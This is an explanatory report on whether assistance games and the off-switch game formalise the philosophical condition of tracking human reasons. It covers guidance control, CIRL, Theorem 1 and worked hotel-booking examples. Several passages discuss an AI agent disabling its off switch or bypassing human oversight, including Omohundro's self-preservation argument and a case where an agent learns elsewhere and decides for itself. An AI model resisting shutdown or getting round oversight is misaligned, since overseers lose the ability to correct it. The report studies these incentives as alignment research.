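# Assistance games and off-switch deference as formal models of tracking human reasons

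## Background: tracking human reasons, and assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI agent that serves a person without fully knowing what she wants. The agent and the human receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on, so the agent has to treat her actions as evidence about her preferences. Computer scientists at Berkeley published the first formal version in 2016. The idea of tracking comes from philosophical work on autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners had accepted the principle that such weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", and two philosophers at Delft tried to say what this requires. Part of their answer is that a system must track human reasons, which means that its behaviour must respond to those reasons and would change if they did.

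Tracking human reasons and assistance games look similar. If they match exactly, theorems about assistance games also apply to one kind of human control, and engineers could mathematically check a requirement that philosophers have mostly stated in words. Whether they match depends on the details of both definitions, and the definition of tracking human reasons starts from an account of when people are responsible for what they do.

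### Guidance control

*Responsibility and Control* (1998), by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, asks what control a person needs over an action to be morally responsible for it. Their answer is guidance control, which does not require that she could have done something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them among the compatibilists (philosophers who think people can be responsible even if prior causes determine their actions) who deny that the freedom to do otherwise has any connection with responsible agency. Guidance control depends on the "mechanism" that produced the action, which is ordinarily the person's own deliberation. The mechanism has to be moderately reasons-responsive, and it has to be her own.

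Reasons-responsiveness consists of receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons recognised. Fischer and Ravizza require much more receptivity than reactivity. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) quotes their book's definition, which requires receptivity to be "regular", meaning that the person must recognise reasons in a pattern that an outsider who knew her values and beliefs would find understandable. Suppose Eric counts a price of $1,000 as a reason against buying a Super Bowl ticket, but would not count $1,001 or $5,000 as one. He recognises a reason at one price without grasping it, so his receptivity is not regular. Reactivity need only be "weak", meaning that in at least one possible scenario the same mechanism, faced with a sufficient reason to do otherwise, acts on it.

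The standard illustration of the gap between receptivity and reactivity is a person with agoraphobia. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe a man who stays indoors while someone in the street needs a rescue that would put him at no serious risk. He accepts that he ought to help, but his phobia makes it extremely hard for him to do so. On their reading, he lacks the control that responsibility requires because his reactivity is impaired, even though his receptivity is intact.

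That verdict is less secure than it looks, because requiring only one favourable scenario is a weak test. Coates and Swenson discuss Marcia, whose depression keeps her on the couch when she has promised to fetch a friend from the airport. They count her as weakly reactive, since she would get up if the flat were on fire or if a credible caller offered her a million dollars to leave it. An agoraphobic who would run from a burning house also passes this test. Michael McKenna has asked for more than one such scenario. Coates and Swenson take no side on the threshold, but they propose that reactivity comes in degrees, and that a person is more responsible the less the world would have to differ for the mechanism to react. How much responsiveness is enough is therefore an open question even for people, and the same question arises for machines.

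A mechanism is the agent's own when she has taken responsibility for it. This means she sees, on the basis of evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to her because of those effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is therefore still responsible for the outcome. Brainwashing and subliminal persuasion fail this condition, even when the resulting behaviour responds very well to reasons.

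### From reasons-responsiveness to tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to derive design requirements from the principle of meaningful human control. The principle had wide support, but neither regulators nor engineers knew what followed from it. Having a human "in the loop" was clearly not enough, because an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is present and has causal influence but little control. They began by broadening what counts as the mechanism through which people act. Some philosophers of mind hold that human thinking extends into tools and surroundings, and on that view an autonomous system can be part of this mechanism. The requirement that the mechanism respond to reasons then applies to the system too.

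Second, they borrowed a precise sense of "respond" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick was concerned with justified beliefs that are true only by luck. Suppose you are watching Federer about to beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final and go to make coffee. While you are away, rain stops play and the broadcaster shows last year's final, which Federer also won. You come back, see him win, switch off and conclude that he is champion. Play resumes, and he does win. Your belief is true and justified, but according to Nozick you did not know it, because you would have believed the same if Federer had lost. On his account, a person knows a proposition P only if P is true, she believes it, and two conditionals hold: if P were false she would not believe it, and if P were true she would. Her belief then tracks the fact as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature.

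These conditionals are subjunctive, meaning that they concern what would happen if things were otherwise, so a record of correct outputs cannot establish them by itself. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the right reading in a room that happens to be at 20 degrees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the point with a well-known image classifier that learned to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It labelled new pictures correctly, but it had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not. It would have answered "wolf" if shown a husky in the snow. To track wolves, it would have to answer "wolf" for wolves and "husky" or "not a wolf" for huskies, over a great variety of possible backgrounds.

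The tracking condition applies this test to control. To be under meaningful human control, a decision-making system must be demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software separate the person from the effect. The system must track both the morally relevant facts in the world, such as whether there are children at a target, and the reasons of the people who use it, so that its behaviour would change if their reasons differed in a morally relevant way. A system that does neither resembles the agoraphobic, or a person on a potent drug. In each case a human mind causes the behaviour without rationally governing it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not exclude probabilistic systems. They accept that in practice somebody has to set a threshold for how reliably the system must respond, and that the threshold will vary with the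 setting. For example, a healthcare robot should be more responsive to a user's distress than a robot in a shop.

A companion condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for it.

### Whose reasons, and of what kind

"System" here means more than the device. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, count the driver, the car, the road, the signals and the legal rules as parts of one driving system, and want every part to respond to reasons. Control can therefore improve without changes to the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists, which may still be under meaningful human control if planners give automated vehicles their own lanes.

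The definition requires only that the reasons belong to human beings, who may be designers, programmers or legislators rather than the operator. An automated car should obey traffic law even if its passenger would rather roll through a stop sign. The people whose reasons the system tracks may also be in the wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They conclude that the weapon does track the relevant reasons, namely hers, and that she is culpable. Control in this sense is necessary for good conduct by a machine but does not guarantee it. They also acknowledge that people who agree on the definition can still disagree about whose reasons are relevant in a given case.

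Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also place reasons on a scale from proximal to distal, according to how close they are to the action. For example, the reasons a car steers right are, from most proximal to most distal, that the driver intends to steer right, wants to leave the highway, plans to go home and sleep well, and wants to do well in her job. Proximal reasons are simpler and usually closer in time to the behaviour, but only their position relative to other reasons makes them proximal. A Mars rover that acts about 14 minutes late on an intention to avoid a crater is still responding to a proximal reason.

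A system can track a person's proximal reasons and miss the more distal ones. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the driver had left the controls alone for a long time, so he meant to hand over the driving. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, and in that limited sense it tracked his proximal reasons. But it was not built to detect that he was no longer ready to intervene and then to slow down on its own, as it would have had to do to track his more distal reason, which was to arrive alive.

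Veluwenkamp (2022) draws a different distinction, between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is the consideration a person acts on, and on the account he uses it is a mental state, a belief paired with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the act. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. She could also know that it will rain and fail to see that this is a reason to take an umbrella. Both kinds of reason occur at every point on the proximity scale. A driver may wrongly believe that this exit leads home, or that an early night will help her career. Philosophers dispute which kind a system ought to track, and the answer matters whenever the human is wrong about something.

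### The assistance game

Kozlovski (2025) writes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that tracking requires a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them against each other and act on the balance. He calls this a form of the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually value. Assistance games state that problem formally. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the first version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) presented CIRL, which has one human and one agent, as the base case of a wider class of assistance games.

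The starting point for assistance games was ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from her behaviour on the assumption that the behaviour is optimal. It has two defects as a method for building a helpful machine. First, an agent that watched someone make coffee every morning and copied her reward function would seek coffee for itself. The remedy is to give the agent the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, the technique assumes that she performs the task efficiently while the agent only watches. It has no place for a person who explains things or shows the agent where the spare filters are, or for an agent that asks questions, as a good assistant would.

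A CIRL game therefore has two players with identical payoffs. Formally it consists of:

- a set S of world states, which both players observe;
- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and a set of actions for the agent, A_R;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which gives the probability of each next state;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where the true one, θ, stays fixed throughout and only the human observes it;
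- a reward r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive;
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and parameter, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. Both then receive the reward and see each other's action, and the transition rule determines the next state. The human's policy can depend on θ and on the history of states and actions. The agent's policy can depend only on that history, which excludes the rewards even though they count towards the agent's score.

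The agent can update its belief about θ after observing the human's action, a_H. For each candidate θ, it multiplies the prior probability, P(θ), by P(a_H | θ), the probability that a human with that parameter would have taken that action. It then rescales the results to sum to one, so P(θ | a_H) is proportional to P(a_H | θ) · P(θ). The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the option's value under each θ, weighted by the updated probabilities. The update depends on P(a_H | θ), which is a model of how the human behaves.

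Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. She moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The agent moves second and can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples exactly when θ is below one third, and the agent knows this. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and one third, with a mean of one sixth. Because it will get no further evidence, its best move is to act as though θ were equal to that mean. They prove that this holds for any game with a learning phase followed by a phase in which the agent works alone. The agent therefore makes 90 staples, which have an expected value of 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch and 15 for the paperclips.

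Longer games look far harder, since each player's best policy depends on the other's. Problems in which several players act on different private information are among the hardest in planning theory. CIRL games avoid most of this difficulty because θ is their only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any CIRL game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for a single actor who cannot see the whole state and keeps probabilities over the hidden part. In the reduced problem, a coordinator sees whatever both players see and gives each of them a rule. The human's rule has the form "if θ is this, do that". The number of hidden states is only the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ.

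It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends on the history only through the current state and the agent's belief about θ. Under these policies, the agent takes the same action after any two histories that leave it in the same state with the same belief, so what the human wants can affect its actions only through that belief. The theorem describes the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a real human to follow her half of the plan.

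### Why the human should teach

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human demonstrates a task as an expert would, maximizing reward as if no agent were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some games this is not her best strategy, even when the agent expects it. The office supplies example shows why. Acting as if alone, she makes two staples if θ is below one half, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly one half. An agent that expects this and sees two staples estimates the mean of θ as one quarter and makes 90 staples.

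If θ is 0.49, she is almost indifferent. Her two staples are worth 1.02 to her and the agent's 90 are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, the agent infers that she is indifferent, and its 50 of each are worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the agent's. In general, making two staples gives a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each gives 51. These are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446, and by symmetry the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. Between those limits she does better to make one of each. The shared reward therefore gives her an incentive to teach the agent, even though her objective has no separate term for teaching.

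Averaged over all values of θ, the total reward in this example rises from 69 to roughly 69.3, so the theorem shows that teaching can increase the reward but gives little indication of how much. An experiment in the same paper gives a better idea of when teaching matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot on a grid where reward varied from place to place. In the first half of each game, a simulated human steered while the robot inferred the reward function. In the second half, the robot started from a random position and acted alone. In an expert demonstration, the simulated human went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. In an instructive demonstration, computed by an approximate algorithm, the simulated human visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features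 to learn, the instructive demonstrations left the robot with a better estimate and a smaller loss of reward. The experiment shows what a human would gain by teaching, but because no people took part, it doesn't show whether anyone teaches this way.

A follow-up varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human's behaviour to be, and the robot's losses were smallest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching the human. If it expects perfect behaviour, many reward functions would lead to the same path, so the human cannot show the robot which one is correct.

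### The question in exact form

Nozick's conditionals carry over to the game with θ in the place of the fact:

1. If the human's reward parameter were θ, and the agent were to play the game with her, the agent would do what θ favours.
2. If the parameter were θ′ instead, and θ′ favoured something else, the agent would do that other thing.

In the office-supplies game, whether the agent tracks the human's reasons depends on the human as much as on the agent. The agent's best output is the mixed batch whenever θ lies between 4/9 and 5/9, a ninth of the whole range. If the human acts as if alone, the agent chooses the wrong output almost everywhere in that band, because she behaves the same way at θ = 0.49 as at θ = 0.1. If she teaches, the agent errs only in two narrow intervals at the edges of the band, which together make up about a quarter of one per cent of the whole range. The agent maximises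 expected reward correctly in both cases. Any tracking is therefore achieved by the human and the agent together, which fits the Delft view that control belongs to the whole human-machine system.

The formal definition also makes assumptions about matters that philosophers leave open. Both players see the state of the world, so the factual half of dual tracking is satisfied by assumption. There is one human, and only her reasons count. Her parameter θ never changes during a game, so the conditionals compare games with different values of θ, and the model doesn't cover a human who changes her mind halfway through. The definition does leave open what θ represents. It could encode what motivates her or what in fact counts in favour of an act, and it could describe a wish to brake now or a plan to arrive safely. The simplest test is the off-switch game, a one-step assistance game in which the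 agent may let the human decide whether it goes ahead. For that game and for richer ones, the question is whether an agent that solves the game satisfies the subjunctive conditionals of tracking, and for which human reasons.

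## Proofs that an uncertain agent defers to a rational human

The off-switch game models a machine that can stop people from switching it off. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with almost any goal would have a reason to do this, since a machine that is off cannot pursue its goal. Stuart Russell's version is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Others replied that an AI system would resist only if somebody had programmed it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the researchers who had introduced CIRL, reduced this dispute to a single decision that can be solved by hand. The final version of the paper came out in 2017.

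Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were responding to a 2015 attempt by Nate Soares and colleagues to adjust an agent's utility function so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. The most Soares and colleagues could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists other proposals of the time, such as keeping the agent from learning that shutdown is possible, or giving it a preference for being off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead left the agent uncertain about its objective and had it treat a press of the switch as evidence about that objective.

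If an agent will get no further evidence about its objective, as in the office-supplies game, its uncertainty doesn't affect what it should do, because only the mean of its belief matters. When a human can switch the agent off, the human's choice provides further evidence, so the best action depends on more than the mean.

### Three moves

The agent is considering one action, a, such as booking a hotel for the human. The action's utility to her is U_a. Shutdown has utility zero, so U_a measures how much better or worse off she is with the action than without it. She knows U_a, as Wängberg and colleagues state explicitly, but the agent has only a prior over it. U_a plays the role that θ plays in CIRL.

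The agent moves first. It can act at once, which covers every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, which means that it tells her what it proposes to do and waits while she either allows the action or switches the agent off. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Agent's move | If the human would switch it off | If the human would allow the action |
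|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U_a | U_a |
| Defer | 0 | U_a |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The game lets the agent choose whether the human gets a say. Hadfield-Menell explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) that the game is meant to measure the agent's incentive to accept oversight, which is possible only if the agent can also avoid it.

The human's policy, π(U_a), is the probability that she allows an action worth U_a to her. A rational human allows it whenever U_a is zero or more and otherwise presses the switch, so her π is always either 1 or 0. The incentive to defer is the expected utility of deferring minus that of the agent's best alternative:

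Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

### Theorem 1

The derivation takes a few lines if we split the agent's prior into good cases, where U_a is positive, and bad cases, where it is negative. Let G be the expected gain from the good cases, which is their probability multiplied by the mean of U_a in them. Let L be the expected loss from the bad cases, which is their probability multiplied by the mean size of the loss in them.

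1. Acting at once is worth G − L, because the agent goes ahead in good and bad cases alike.
2. Switching off is worth 0.
3. Deferring to a rational human is worth G, because she allows the action in the good cases and stops it in the bad ones.
4. Deferring therefore beats acting by L, and beats switching off by G.
5. Since Δ compares deferring with the better of the two alternatives, it equals the smaller of these margins: Δ = min{G, L}.

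Neither G nor L can be negative, so Δ cannot be negative either. Deferring to a rational human is therefore never worse than the alternatives, which is the first half of Theorem 1. The second half is that deferring is the only optimal move if the agent gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, because G, L and Δ are then all positive. If the agent rules out either possibility, Δ is zero and deferring ties with acting or with switching off.

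The prior can have any shape. Wängberg and colleagues reach the same result from a more general formula, in which the value of deferring depends on how likely the action is to be good, the average gain if it is good and loss if it is bad, and how likely the human is to decide correctly in each case. For a human who always decides correctly, the formula reduces to G. They also point out that the game fits any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a person, not just those involving off switches.

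The result also holds without averaging. If the human is rational, deferring yields U_a when U_a is positive and zero when it is negative, the best available outcome in each case. Deferring therefore never does worse than acting or switching off. Even an agent that did not maximise expected utility would have no reason to bypass the human, as long as it never preferred one option to another that did at least as well in every case.

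The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The agent's objective is the human's utility, whatever that is.
- The human knows what the action is worth to her, and allows it exactly when that is zero or more.
- The agent is certain that she decides in this way.
- Asking her costs nothing, and the agent carries out her decision.
- For deferring to be strictly better, the agent must think that the action could be good and that it could be bad.

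Deference does not require an accurate prior. An agent could be badly wrong about how likely the human is to want the action and still defer, as long as it had not ruled out either sign of U_a. A rational human then decides according to her true U_a, so the action happens if it would benefit her and would not have happened if it would have harmed her. Both of Nozick's conditionals therefore hold for the one question she decides, whether she is better off with the action. An agent that was certain the action was good could violate the second conditional. It would gain nothing by asking, so it might act at once, and it would have done so even if she had wanted the opposite.

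### Booking a hotel

Russell illustrates the theorem with a personal assistant, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through the numbers. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be any value between −40 and 60. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will approve with 60% probability, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

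The difference of 8 is L, the expected loss from the bad cases. There is a 40% chance that Alice doesn't want the hotel, and when she doesn't, the average loss is 20. Her veto lets Rob avoid this loss without reducing its payoff when she says yes.

Neth then makes Rob more confident. If the utility lies between −10 and 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, and booking at once is worth 40. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only 0.5 more than booking at once.

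The incentive to ask, Δ, has fallen to a sixteenth of what it was, from 8 to 0.5, while Rob's probability that Alice dislikes the hotel has fallen only to a quarter, from 40% to 10%. Δ has fallen further because the average loss when she dislikes it has also fallen to a quarter, from 20 to 5, and L is the product of the two. The theorem guarantees only that Δ is positive, which is enough reason to ask in a game where asking doesn't lower Alice's utility. If the interruption lowered it by one unit, Rob should still ask when Δ is 8 but not when it is 0.5.

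Rob also asks Alice when it expects the booking to be bad for her. Suppose Rob thinks that the utility lies between −60 and 40. The mean is −10, so without Alice's help Rob would do nothing. Asking is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, because there is a 40% chance that she wants the hotel, and the average utility if she does is 20. Rob therefore proposes the booking, since she will turn it down if it is bad for her. In the off-switch game, this means that the agent has no incentive to switch itself off either.

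Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the same pattern for normally distributed priors. The incentive to defer rises with the standard deviation and falls as the mean moves away from zero, so it is largest when the agent has little idea what the human wants and leans neither toward acting nor against it.

### A switch that lightning presses

Suppose that something other than Alice's wishes decides whether the agent stays on, such as lightning or a person who presses the switch without regard to what the action is worth. Let p be the probability that the action goes ahead, independent of U_a. Exposing itself to such a switch is then worth p · E[U_a] to the agent. If E[U_a] is positive, acting at once is worth at least as much, and if it is negative, switching itself off is. The agent does equally well by exposing itself to the switch only if E[U_a] is zero, if p is 1 when E[U_a] is positive,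 or if p is 0 when E[U_a] is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues to be essentially this game, which would explain why the approach of Soares and colleagues could produce nothing better than indifference.

The hotel example shows how much of the value of deferring comes from the connection between Alice's answer and her wishes. In Neth's first case, she approves 60% of the time. A random device that also approved 60% of the time would make deferring worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is less than the 10 that Rob gets by booking at once. Alice's answers make it worth 18. The other 12 units are the covariance between her decision and U_a, a measure of how far her approvals fall on the bookings that are worth more to her. In general:

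E[π(U_a) · U_a] = E[π(U_a)] · E[U_a] + Cov(π(U_a), U_a)

The first term on the right is the value of a random switch with the same approval rate. It cannot exceed the value of the agent's best alternative, so any incentive to defer must come from the second term, the covariance. In Neth's second case, the first term is 0.9 × 40 = 36 and the covariance is 4.5, so deferring is worth 40.5, slightly more than the 40 that Rob could get alone.

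Hadfield-Menell gave Filan the same explanation in words. An agent has this incentive to preserve its off switch only if it does not know whether its action is good and shutdown correlates with the action being bad. An agent that was very unsure of its objective but took presses of its switch to be noise would have no such reason to preserve the switch.

### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reasoning behind Theorem 1 as exactly analogous to the older result that the expected value of free information is never negative. Philosophers usually credit this result to a three-page 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. Good was answering A. J. Ayer, who had asked why it is better to bet on a horse using its probability of winning given a fuller set of facts than its probability given what you know now, if both are correct relative to their evidence. Torsell (2024),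 in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's answer in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

Good's proof compares choosing now with making a free observation and choosing afterwards. For each act j and each result k of the observation, let f(j, k) be the probability of k multiplied by the expected utility of j given k, so that summing f(j, k) over k gives the expected utility of j. Someone who chooses now must pick one act for all the results, so the highest expected utility she can get is the maximum over j of the sum of f(j, k) over k. Someone who observes first can pick the best act for each result, which gives her the sum over k of the maximum of f(j, k) over j. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, and here it is strictly larger unless a single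 act is best whatever the result.

For Rob's first decision, the acts are booking and doing nothing, and the results are Alice's yes and her no. Booking contributes 18 if she says yes and −8 if she says no, while doing nothing contributes zero either way. If Rob chooses now, its best act is to book at once, which gives 18 − 8 = 10. If it defers and hears her answer first, it books only if she says yes, which gives 18 + 0 = 18.

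The proof assumes that the person choosing maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalization, which means that after learning a fact she gives every hypothesis the probability it previously had conditional on that fact. It also assumes she is certain in advance that she will do both. Making the observation must take no time or money and lose her no opportunity. It may change only her beliefs, not her options, her utilities or the relevant facts. Exactly one of the possible results must occur.

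Ahmed and Salow show in *Don't Look Now* how the theorem can fail without the last of these conditions. Imagine a clock with a single hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, which you can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, you see only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the evidence favours "even" when the truth is "odd", and the reverse happens when the hand is at an even position. Now suppose you can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the position is even, or 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is odd. If you look first, you will buy the losing bet, and you can work this out before you look. Good's proof doesn't apply because the possible pieces of evidence overlap. For example, what you learn at 53 does not rule out 52. Alice's answers don't have this problem as long as Rob can tell a yes from a no.

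Neth doubts that AI agents would meet the other conditions. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, and a sufficiently advanced agent would probably assign some probability to updating incorrectly. Even a small probability of this can make it rational, in some situations, to turn down free information. Neth also discusses different decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, under which an agent may avoid evidence because it might be misleading.

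These doubts weaken Theorem 1 less than they weaken the general claim that agents value information, because deferring is not quite the same as learning. Neth himself points out that an agent that defers can no longer hear a no and book anyway. If Alice's decision takes effect automatically, the agent does not have to update correctly, or at all, after she answers. A rational and truthful human also does not supply the misleading evidence that a cautious agent would fear. The closest general principle, which Ahmed and Salow defend in place of Good's, is to make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. This requires no learning, since a computer could place a bet according to a fact that you never find out. Under their principle, you can choose among all the ways your act could depend on the answer, including ignoring it. Deferring is just one of these ways,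 in which the agent books if Alice says yes and doesn't if she says no. It is the best of them when her answers are always right, and the analogy with Good's theorem holds for such a human.

The requirement that information be free might also fail. Neth observes that a proposal might change what Alice wants, and that an agent rewarded for satisfying her preferences might gain by making them easier to satisfy. The off-switch game rules this out by keeping U_a fixed. It also makes the human's decision the agent's only source of information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. With other sources available, an agent might disable its switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. If the human never errs, this can do no better than deferring, so the limitation matters mainly when the human can err.

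### What extra uncertainty costs

The incentive to defer grows with uncertainty, so a designer might want to make the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine the drawbacks of doing this. They imagine a designer programming an agent for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how U_a varies across customers, and the agent will receive a noisy signal of what its customer wants. The designer can make the agent more uncertain by programming it to believe that the signal is noisier than it is.

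The results rest on the assumption that the customers' utilities and the noise are both normally distributed. The incentive to defer keeps rising as the agent becomes more uncertain, but the customer's average utility peaks when the standard deviation of the agent's belief equals that of the correct Bayesian posterior, the belief that follows from the true prior and the true level of noise. Beyond that point, the designer can strengthen the incentive to defer only by making the agent less useful.

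The peak is where one would expect it to be from decision theory, because an agent that maximises expected utility under the correct probabilities cannot do better, on average, by using incorrect ones. Excess uncertainty does no harm in the basic game with a rational human, because the agent defers anyway and she can veto any bad action, so she still gets the best outcome. The harm depends on features that the basic game lacks, such as noise in what the customer conveys and a choice among several possible proposals.

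If Rob can choose among fifty hotels but can propose only one to Alice, her veto protects her from a bad hotel but doesn't tell Rob which hotel she would like best. Rob has to judge that from the evidence it already has about her. If its designer has taught it to distrust that evidence, it will fall back on what customers like on average, and Alice may end up with a mediocre hotel or none. In the computed results, the loss of value becomes steeper as the number of available actions increases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this trend in their plots but do not prove it. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, that an underconfident one will be ineffective, and that giving an agent an incentive to accept oversight is probably harder when its decisions are more complex.

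## Conceptual analysis: is deferring to a choice the same as responding to reasons?

Under the conditions of Theorem 1, an uncertain agent's behaviour tracks a rational human's choice. Whether it also tracks her reasons depends on how the parts of an assistance game correspond to the parts of reasons-responsiveness. Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem but does not work out this correspondence. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) discusses both assistance games and guidance control, but uses guidance control to ask whether an AI system could itself have moral agency. The mapping below is this report's own.

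### Receptivity and reactivity in the two games

In a full assistance game, receptivity corresponds to updating beliefs, and reactivity corresponds to changing action when the new beliefs make a different option best.

An agent that maximises expected utility is far more reactive to reasons than Fischer and Ravizza require people to be. They require only that the mechanism act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible scenario. This agent acts on every change of belief that alters which option is best. Unlike the agoraphobic, it can't see what it ought to do and be unable to do it. If it fails to respond to a reason, the fault is in its beliefs or the model it uses to form them. For example, if Rob's prior assigns zero probability to Alice minding noise, Rob will keep proposing noisy hotels however often she rejects them for that reason.

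The formalism does not guarantee regular receptivity, which requires recognizing reasons in an understandable pattern. Eric lacked it because he counted only a price of exactly $1,000 as a reason against buying his ticket. Θ may contain any reward function, including one on which Alice objects to paying $300 for a room but not $301. A designer who wants Rob to recognize reasons of price in an understandable pattern has to choose a prior under which the reward falls steadily as the price rises.

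In the off-switch game, by contrast, Alice recognises the reasons for and against the booking, and Rob carries out her answer. Taken alone, Rob is receptive only to her yes or no. If Alice and Rob together form the mechanism, as the Delft view of systems allows, she supplies its receptivity to reasons and Rob its reactivity.

A coffee machine with an ordinary switch passes this test too, since it runs if Alice leaves it on and stops if she turns it off. The theorem also covers situations in which the machine could get round the switch. A coffee machine never has that option, but a capable agent might, and one with a positive incentive to defer would still leave the decision to her. An agent that was merely indifferent to shutdown would have no such incentive. The incentive matters because tracking concerns what a system would do if circumstances were different, including if it had the means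 to escape control. The best case for the mapping is therefore that assistance games give an agent a motive to remain responsive after it has become able to do otherwise.

### What a refusal tells the agent

In the off-switch game, the action depends only on whether U_a is positive or negative. If Alice turns down the hotel, Rob doesn't book it, whether she objects to the price or the noise. This is not yet a failure to respond to reasons, because when the only options are to book and not to book, an assistant who understood her perfectly would do the same in both cases. Her reason for refusing matters once the assistant has something else to do afterwards.

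Suppose Rob also has to plan Alice's next trip. It knows that she minds either price or noise, and thinks the two equally likely. The hotel it has just proposed was expensive and slightly noisy. Rob estimates that she would reject it with probability 0.9 if she minds price and 0.3 if she minds noise, since other considerations that it can't observe also affect her decision. She rejects it. The probability that she minds price becomes

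P(price | rejection) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

For the next trip, Rob can propose a cheap hotel on a loud street or an expensive one in a quiet garden. The cheap hotel is worth 20 to her if she cares about price, the quiet one is worth 24 if she cares about noise, and she will refuse whichever doesn't suit her. Before she rejected the first hotel, the quiet hotel was the better proposal, with an expected value of 12 against 10. Now the cheap one is better, at 15 against 6. If she had accepted the first hotel, the probability that she cares about price would have fallen to 0.125, and Rob would still have proposed the quiet one.

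Rob now responds, imperfectly, to something more specific than whether Alice liked the first hotel. The next proposal suits her 90% of the time if she minds price, but only 70% of the time if she minds noise, because in the other 30% of those cases she rejects the first hotel for some other reason and Rob draws the wrong conclusion. A second rejection of a similar hotel, if independent of the first given what she minds, would raise the probability that she minds price from 0.75 to 0.9. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that tracking needs a threshold of reliability, and a calculation like this gives the figure that someone would have to compare with that threshold.

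A system can also respond to something that merely accompanies the reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a British naval defence system in the Falklands War that, on their account, classified an incoming Argentine missile as friendly because it was of a French type. The commanders wanted to shoot down enemy missiles, but the system was built to shoot down missiles with certain physical features. Rob could make a similar mistake if every expensive hotel it proposed was also in the city centre. Alice's refusals would then be just as good evidence that she dislikes the centre as that she minds the price.

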